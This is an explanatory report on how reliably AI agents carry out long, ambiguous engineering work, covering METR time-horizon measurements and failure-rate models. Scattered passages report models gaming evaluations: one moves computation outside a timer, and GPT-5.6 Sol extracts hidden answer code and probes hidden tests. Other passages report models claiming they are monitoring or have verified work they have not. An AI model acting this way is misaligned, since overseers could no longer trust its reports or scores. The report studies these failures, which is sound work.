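# Reliability and self-direction in AI engineering agents: long ambiguous tasks, verification and judgement

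## What does it mean for an AI agent to direct its own engineering work?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. As of late 2026, agents finish many well-specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person days. People still decide which tasks are worth doing, settle what unclear requests mean and check the results. A self-directed agent would take over much of this work, choosing, ordering and revising its own goals within a broad mandate, without step-by-step instructions.

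One explanation for why people keep these decisions is that agents are unreliable on long, ambiguous work, which would make unreliability the main obstacle to agents running engineering projects by themselves. Whether this explanation holds depends a good deal on what counts as "unreliable".

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, by repeatedly computing and adding the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, ordinary software that supplies tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, the harness executes it and adds the output to the text that the model processes next. For example, a model working on a slow program might list the files, open the one most likely to be causing the delay, time it, change four lines,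 run the tests, get an error message and change one line back. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

The choice of harness can change results a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that does heavy numerical work. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of human effort.

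At each step, a model can use only what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. By April 2026, Anthropic was testing models with windows of a million tokens, the length of several long novels. Days of test logs and file listings can fill even a window that size, and the harness then has to drop or summarise older material. The model can save notes in memory files and load them at the start of a later session, or give subtasks to sub-agents, separate copies of itself that report back. Both methods help, but both can fail. Anthropic describes a session in which an engineer asked Claude Opus 4.8 to watch a set of proposed code changes and fix any that failed their automated tests. The agent reported that it was watching, although its sub-agents had already exited. After a correction, it wrote itself a rule about this in its memory files, then broke the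 rule several times.

Developers first train the model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. For software, the scoring program is often a test suite, which runs quickly and takes little compute. A week-long project whose value becomes clear six months later provides no comparable score. This difference is one possible explanation for where agents are strong and weak, but it is unproven.

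A score is also only an approximation of what someone wants. One of Anthropic's evaluations asked for faster training of a small language model. Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that the timer did not cover, so the timer measured almost none of the work. Anthropic discarded such runs.

### From a ticket to a mandate

Suppose a company spends heavily on training its own models and wants to spend less. In the narrowest version of this task, an engineer writes a ticket explaining that the nightly training job leaves its processors idle while data loads. The engineer asks the agent to fix this by loading the next batch in advance, and requires that all existing tests pass and the job finish at least 10% sooner. The engineer has already made nearly every decision. The agent chooses which lines to change, and an automated check can show by the next morning whether it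 has succeeded.

Suppose the engineer asks instead for a 20% lower bill on the same job, with no loss of accuracy. Now the agent picks the method. It might use less precise arithmetic, move the job to cheap machines that the cloud provider can reclaim at any time, or save progress less often. The bill and the accuracy can still be measured, but the agent decides how many runs to average over and whether a drop of 0.1 percentage points is a real loss or noise. It also decides how much weight to give the risk that a machine fails with no recent save.

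An agent might also get an open mandate, such as a week to "make our training jobs cheaper". It has to work out which jobs are meant, and whether "cheaper" refers only to cloud fees or also counts the hours researchers spend waiting. The agent could cut the bill most by cancelling one team's experiments, but whether that would help or harm the company depends on what it is trying to achieve this quarter, which perhaps nobody wrote down. The agent also has to order the work, abandon an approach that isn't working, decide when to ask for help and whom to ask, and notice when something it learns should change the goal, such as that half the cost comes from a job nobody needs. A program can confirm at the end of the week that the bill is lower, but it takes a knowledgeable person, or a few more months, to tell whether the week was well spent.

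The ticket is a verifiable task, meaning that a program or proof checker can quickly decide whether it succeeded. The mandate is a judgement task, and it is also ambiguous because its wording fits several results, only some of which the company wants. A task's length is separate from both of these properties. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, work they thought would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But Anthropic passes on a warning that the problem may be unusually easy to verify, because it had a narrow scope, a clear signal of success, fast feedback and few ties to other code. The testers also saw the model judge the quality of its own ideas poorly and draw conclusions more confident than the evidence allowed.

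Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a task closer to an open mandate. Models had to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked. An early version of Opus 5, which scores about as well as Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's automated tests, tried twice. One attempt yielded 17 unranked designs after the agent gave up on avoiding the related protein. The other yielded nothing, and the agent went silent for the last eight hours. Both times it had got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to generalize from, but they show that an agent may have to decide how much checking is enough, which ticket writers don't normally have to specify.

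Agents seem to do little of this deciding in practice. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of agent use among its own researchers, sorts the work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Between January and August 2026, agent output grew in every category the company tracked, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. The measure is crude because it counts tokens, and a decision that redirects a month of work may take one sentence. Still, the result is consistent with the company's statement that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

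### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Capability is whether an agent can succeed at a task, and reliability is how dependably it succeeds across repeated runs, changed conditions and unfamiliar tasks. An agent can be capable but very unreliable. For example, if each run independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 runs is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, but the chance that the next three runs all succeed is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

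Somebody who wants to know whether an ability exists at all should look at the first number, and for most of its automated research tests of Opus 4.6 Anthropic ran 30 trials and reported the best score. A manager who means to leave an agent alone for a week needs something nearer the second. (Researchers often put the two together as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which they predict that an agent will succeed at a stated rate.)

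The small-model training test is a real case close to the narrow ticket above. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by a factor of about 33 on average, compared with 51 for Opus 4.7 on identical hardware, although the two models' best attempts were close. Opus 4.8 usually made one round of follow-up improvements, treated the result as sufficient and stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model probably had the capability but used it less consistently. The gap in reliability therefore came from a choice about when to stop, which is a small part of directing one's own work.

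### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI has set target dates for AI to move from working on tickets to working under mandates. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) reported that the company used an October 2025 livestream to announce goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. The Information attributed the forecast to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who gave March 2028 as the date for the researcher.

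On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the researcher less precisely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Harvey said it would handle entire research projects.

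The main difference between OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher is who defines the task, since the intern already works on tasks that last days. OpenAI still wants the researcher to work under human supervision. The intern is defined by what it can do, with no required success rate. In OpenAI's own data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

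### Where the claim comes from

Much of the support for the idea that unreliability separates the intern from the researcher comes from Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of each new model. The fullest wording is in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. It compares the model with an L4, Anthropic's entry-level grade for researchers and engineers, and lists as major reported weaknesses "self-managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding org priorities, taste, verification", as well as instruction following and "epistemics", which roughly means asserting things only as firmly as the evidence warrants.

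Anthropic gives this list while arguing that the model cannot replace its research staff and therefore falls short of a risk threshold in its safety policy. It does not rank the items or state in that passage that unreliability is the main obstacle to autonomous projects. That claim is an inference from the list, which supports it only in part. Verification and instruction following are reliability problems in the ordinary sense. Taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas, designs or questions are worth the effort, may not be, because an agent could reliably pick the same mediocre design every time. Trouble with organisational priorities may arise partly because nobody has told the agent what they are.

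The list of shortcomings goes back at least to the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, in which Anthropic named two persistent gaps: "self-managing week-long tasks with typical ambiguity" and understanding the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs. Staff also complained that the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions and struggled to revise plans when new information came in. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. With some handholding, it sometimes did a week's work in under a day.

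Both lists are based on small staff surveys. In February, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether three months of work on the harness and tools would probably make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then followed up with the last five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with their optimism. All five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the headline figure became 0 of 16. Anthropic doesn't report following up with the eleven sceptics, so the process could only lower the count. In April, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up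 conversations would have lowered these numbers too, but did not hold any.

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work autonomously, criticised this kind of evidence in May 2026. It was reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report on Opus 4.6, not the April survey. METR argued that the survey results in the report were weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, but for other reasons, including its own evaluations. The complaint about sample size applies equally to the April survey, which had 18 respondents rather than 16. It matters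 less for the list of weaknesses, which describes problems people encountered at work and doesn't depend on how many people responded.

The card for Claude Opus 4.7 later reported a longer survey on Mythos Preview. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, staff were split "almost 50/50" on whether the model could handle week-long ambiguous tasks and leaned towards yes for week-long tasks with a clear scope. If the summary is right, staff thought ambiguity made tasks harder for the model even when length stayed the same.

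For Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic used records of daily use instead of running a new survey. For Mythos 5 in June, it had Claude search 886 uses for clear mistakes. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it was not. Such a search catches visible errors but would mostly miss a week of competent work on the wrong task, so the shift from surveys to transcripts put more emphasis on reliability without showing that taste had improved. In METR's own tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic quotes, the model did misdirect some of its work, making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

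In July, Anthropic still said that AI was speeding up engineering execution, not research judgement. By September, it described the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 as more modest than those of some earlier models. The main weaknesses it reported were that the model stated guesses as fact when they were easy to check, exaggerated what it had done, left important claims unverified, ignored key instructions and made some clear strategic mistakes, such as repeating an action that was not working.

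## How long a task can agents finish, and how often?

Anthropic's lists describe how its models fail, but not how often, or how much the failure rate depends on the size of the task. The most widely used measure of this relationship is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced with a 50% success rate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

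### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so all of them are verifiable.

METR then pays people to attempt the tasks and times them. They are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to slow outliers than an ordinary average. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and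 the ordinary average is two and a half.) Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a test run.

Next, the agent attempts every task several times, usually six, for a total of a thousand runs or more per model. Software and then human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, and METR corrects the scores.

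The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as tasks get longer. METR fits it against the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b).

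Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 8 hours. Then (1/4)^(1/b) must equal 1/5, so b is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The same curve predicts that success declines gradually with task length, from 96% on one-hour tasks to 88% on four-hour tasks and 23% on tasks of 160 hours, about a working month.

### From minutes to a working day

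The March 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It also revised or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. These changes raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

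The larger suite was hard enough for only a few months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that the agent usually failed, and METR needs plenty of those to estimate the horizon precisely. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks.

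On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. In June it reported that the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, which it found more often in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The horizon is shorter if such runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and neither figure shows how the model would have done without cheating.

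### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a harder task suite on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the new suite includes tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than the original ones. It also includes some judgement tasks, on which models did worse than on coding.

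*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days that METR found with the previous suite, so the longer tasks have not revealed a slowdown. At this rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months. If the recent pace holds, two more doublings would bring task length to about a working month by mid-2027, some three years earlier than the original projection.

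The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimate of a week. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In the previous suite, too, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With an error of that size, a task labelled 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

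Some of these errors cancel out across many tasks, but the longest time estimates still tend to be too high, just as the top scorers on an exam tend to have had some luck. METR's rough correction for this noise cut the 50% horizons of the best models of early 2026 by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. METR thought the same noise had made 80% horizons look too short.

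Difficulty also may not keep rising with length in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) made this point a month before the update, when no METR task was longer than about 30 hours. A task that takes a person three weeks may be much harder for an agent than one that takes a week, or it may mostly involve more of the same work.

### How dependable is an agent at its horizon?

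A 50% success rate is a convenient statistical midpoint but a poor standard for delegating work. The table also gives 80% horizons for some models. Those for 2025 models come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that compares METR's results for GPT-5 with those of earlier models. The last column is the value of b that the 50% and 80% horizons imply.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | b |
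|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 0.95 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | just over 1 h | about 0.6 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. This may not mean that models have become less dependable relative to what they can do, because the first three rows of the table use the older suite and much of the remaining difference may come from the shape of the curve.

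A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower overall, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results had only improved. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. METR also tried other curves, including one that assumes failure can happen at any point during the work. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

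The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks used a single value of b for all models. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beats METR's standard method on nearly all of their measures. With a single b, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it adds no information beyond the 50% horizon about which models are more dependable. The falling values of b in the table are therefore weak evidence of a growing reliability problem, and METR's 80% horizons are of little use for detecting one.

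METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If the working week reported in November is one too, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be around eight hours at the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons typical of 2025 models, and nearer four at Opus 4.6's ratio. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates 80% horizons on METR's kind of task from an index of other benchmarks, getting roughly six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's. Both are more than 30 times the horizons Naam derives from the companies' own data on internal work.

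A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. METR's repeated runs showed a mixture of the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if each run were independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the task's length and the model.

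Many failures near the horizon therefore happen on tasks that the agent cannot do at all, so running it again will not help. But unreliability may matter more as tasks get longer. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in METR's suite. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Its failures on the other ten came from unreliability rather than inability. This fits the idea that unreliability grows in importance with task length, but 19 tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

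### What a horizon does not mean

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects several common interpretations of its figures.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks that they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the previous ones.

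METR compares agents with contractors who have never seen the code before, so its two-hour tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who has worked on the same system for years would often need less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do a day of that employee's normal work, much of which also depends on past conversations and unwritten knowledge. The tasks also include no conversation with a person. For this reason, one of the original paper's main authors said in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026) that there was no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

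Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. The note reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

People can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out.

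### Why METR does not publish 99% horizons

For the example agent, whose 50% horizon is 40 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. That estimate comes from extending the curve into a range where METR has too little data to check it.

The January note estimates that measuring 99% reliability would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, whereas the whole suite had 228. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect record on a smaller set would not be convincing evidence of 99% reliability. The tasks would have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem the agent fails on in actual use.

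Tasks used to measure a 99% horizon would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, every model's success rate would level off at 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Most of the tasks would have to be very short, and METR finds short tasks harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is not very strong support, because the same two-parameter curve produces both and, according to the January note, the estimates are not fully independent. An agent could double its 50% horizon several times while still making the same rare, disastrous mistake, and this method would probably not detect it.

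### Criticisms of the human times

Many objections concern the people whose times define the scale. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's contractors had weak incentives to do well, so matching them does not make a model as good as a well-motivated engineer. It defines the horizon differently, based on where the model's success curve crosses the humans'. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this definition would be only 35.9 minutes. The projected date for AI to reach human level would change much less, from early to late 2026.

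METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, so using their times would shorten the estimated task lengths. Two of METR's other choices already make the estimates shorter. It ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, instead of counting them as evidence that a task takes longer, and it uses the geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. METR's main defence in the note is that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a sizeable error in the human times would barely change the doubling time.

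ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this with METR's data. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler has not yet tested whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and could distort the trend as well as the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

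The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. It predicts success well across METR's whole suite, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did. They also found that METR's published horizons closely match their model's general ability scores, more closely than they match the corrected horizons. This suggests that the chart ranks models well even where its times are misleading.

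Outside METR's suite, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of success. It barely predicted success when METR tried the method on video understanding. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours involved. This result remained unexplained in the January note.

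### Criticisms of the tasks

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful that suit a model can add hours to its horizon. METR checked how the results changed without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small group of machine-learning tasks that involve optimising something. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate because the model is unusually good at optimisation in general.

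*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* objects that the resulting uncertainty hides obvious differences. For example, the confidence intervals for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the clearly more capable Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in June 2024, overlap substantially. METR largely agrees. It estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the January note says the true value could easily have been 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The note describes the slope over several years as the paper's most important result, and estimating that slope doesn't require precise figures for any one model. The slope is less helpful to someone deciding whether to let a particular agent do a job unsupervised.

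METR also concedes that its way of choosing tasks may introduce bias. Like most benchmark makers, it builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and machines, but they are still cleaner than most paid work, and agents do worse on messier tasks. A larger suite would not necessarily fix this, because any task that a program can score can also be used to train models with reinforcement learning, which AI companies do extensively. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build scored tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies use for training, which it describes as hard in its January note.

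## Why does success fall as a task gets longer?

METR's curves show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work, counted in human working time. Its chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. (This is the same quantity as METR's 50% horizon.) An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would finish half of all 40-hour tasks, a quarter of 80-hour tasks and an eighth of 120-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

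### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this formula after METR published its first time horizons. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The simplest survival model has a constant hazard rate, meaning the risk of failing in the next minute is the same however long the thing has already lasted. Radioactive atoms behave this way, and agents would too if a long task were a chain of equally risky subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

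An agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. Under the model, if it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord drew the curve for a constant failure rate over METR's results for six models. It fit about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 (15 minutes to 59), and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Ord had not tested the fit formally and asked for someone to do so.

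If the model is right, requiring 99% success instead of 90%, or 99.9% instead of 99%, shortens the tasks an agent can handle by a factor of about ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that each of these steps would take about two more years for tasks of the same length. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, each would take about one year.

The first results that didn't fit a constant failure rate came from humans. People in METR's study succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the graph might combine results from stronger and weaker people.

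In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which adds an exponent k to the formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to decline as the task goes on. k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies three curves to the same agent, which has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The logistic curve comes from the worked example in the previous section.

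| Curve | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success | Success on 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 h | 35 min | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 h | 2 min | 20% |
| Logistic, b = 0.86 | 8 h | 12 min | 23% |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree fairly well near 40 hours, where METR's method is most accurate, but poorly at 99% success. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits the real data slightly better, but that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it is more plausible before looking at the data, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

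### Do agents become more dependable as they go?

The failure rate can decline during a task even if no agent becomes more dependable as it works. A declining rate is therefore not necessarily good news for long projects, though it suggests that an agent that has survived the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next few.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours, and that the agent's risk of failure is constant within each task. Its average success rate is about 48% on eight-hour tasks and 40% on sixteen-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, success would fall from 48% to 23%. The average falls more slowly because most successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks.

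Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic time-horizon curve with b of 1 or less, which includes those of all four models in the previous section's table, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises as the agent works. More data of the same kind would not settle which is true.

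Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If two runs usually end the same way, much of the variation lies between tasks, and a statistician can allow for it. Zhao did this with METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a declining rate for any model. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that Zhao could test most strictly in the newer data. The newer result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

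Even this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons in text before it answers, received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply the result so far by the next number in one list, then add the next number in the other. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. The model attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length.

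The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Success on the early steps also fell in three further experiments on fresh problems. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps than when it had 48.

The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b and most of it on Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens, and the model can process tens of thousands. When Zhao gave it the second half of the long problem as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of the short problems.

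These are small models from 2025 doing sums, and it is unknown whether week-long programming tasks have the same effect. If they do, the extra hours add chances to fail and also make the early hours harder, so the failure rate would rise less during a task than it appears to in METR's data.

### Repairing mistakes

These formulas apply only to mistakes that make the task fail, and many mistakes don't. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of making none, or about 0.004%. If it notices and repairs 99% of its errors, an average of one step in 10,000 leaves an error unrepaired, and its chance of success is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. That chance drops to about 37% if it repairs 90% of its errors, and to less than 1% if it repairs half.

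In a 2023 talk, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that a model that generates text one token at a time must drift away from correct answers. He reasoned that if each token has a small chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that the answer is still correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same calculation and note that it assumes the model is equally accurate at every step, regardless of what came before, and never corrects itself.

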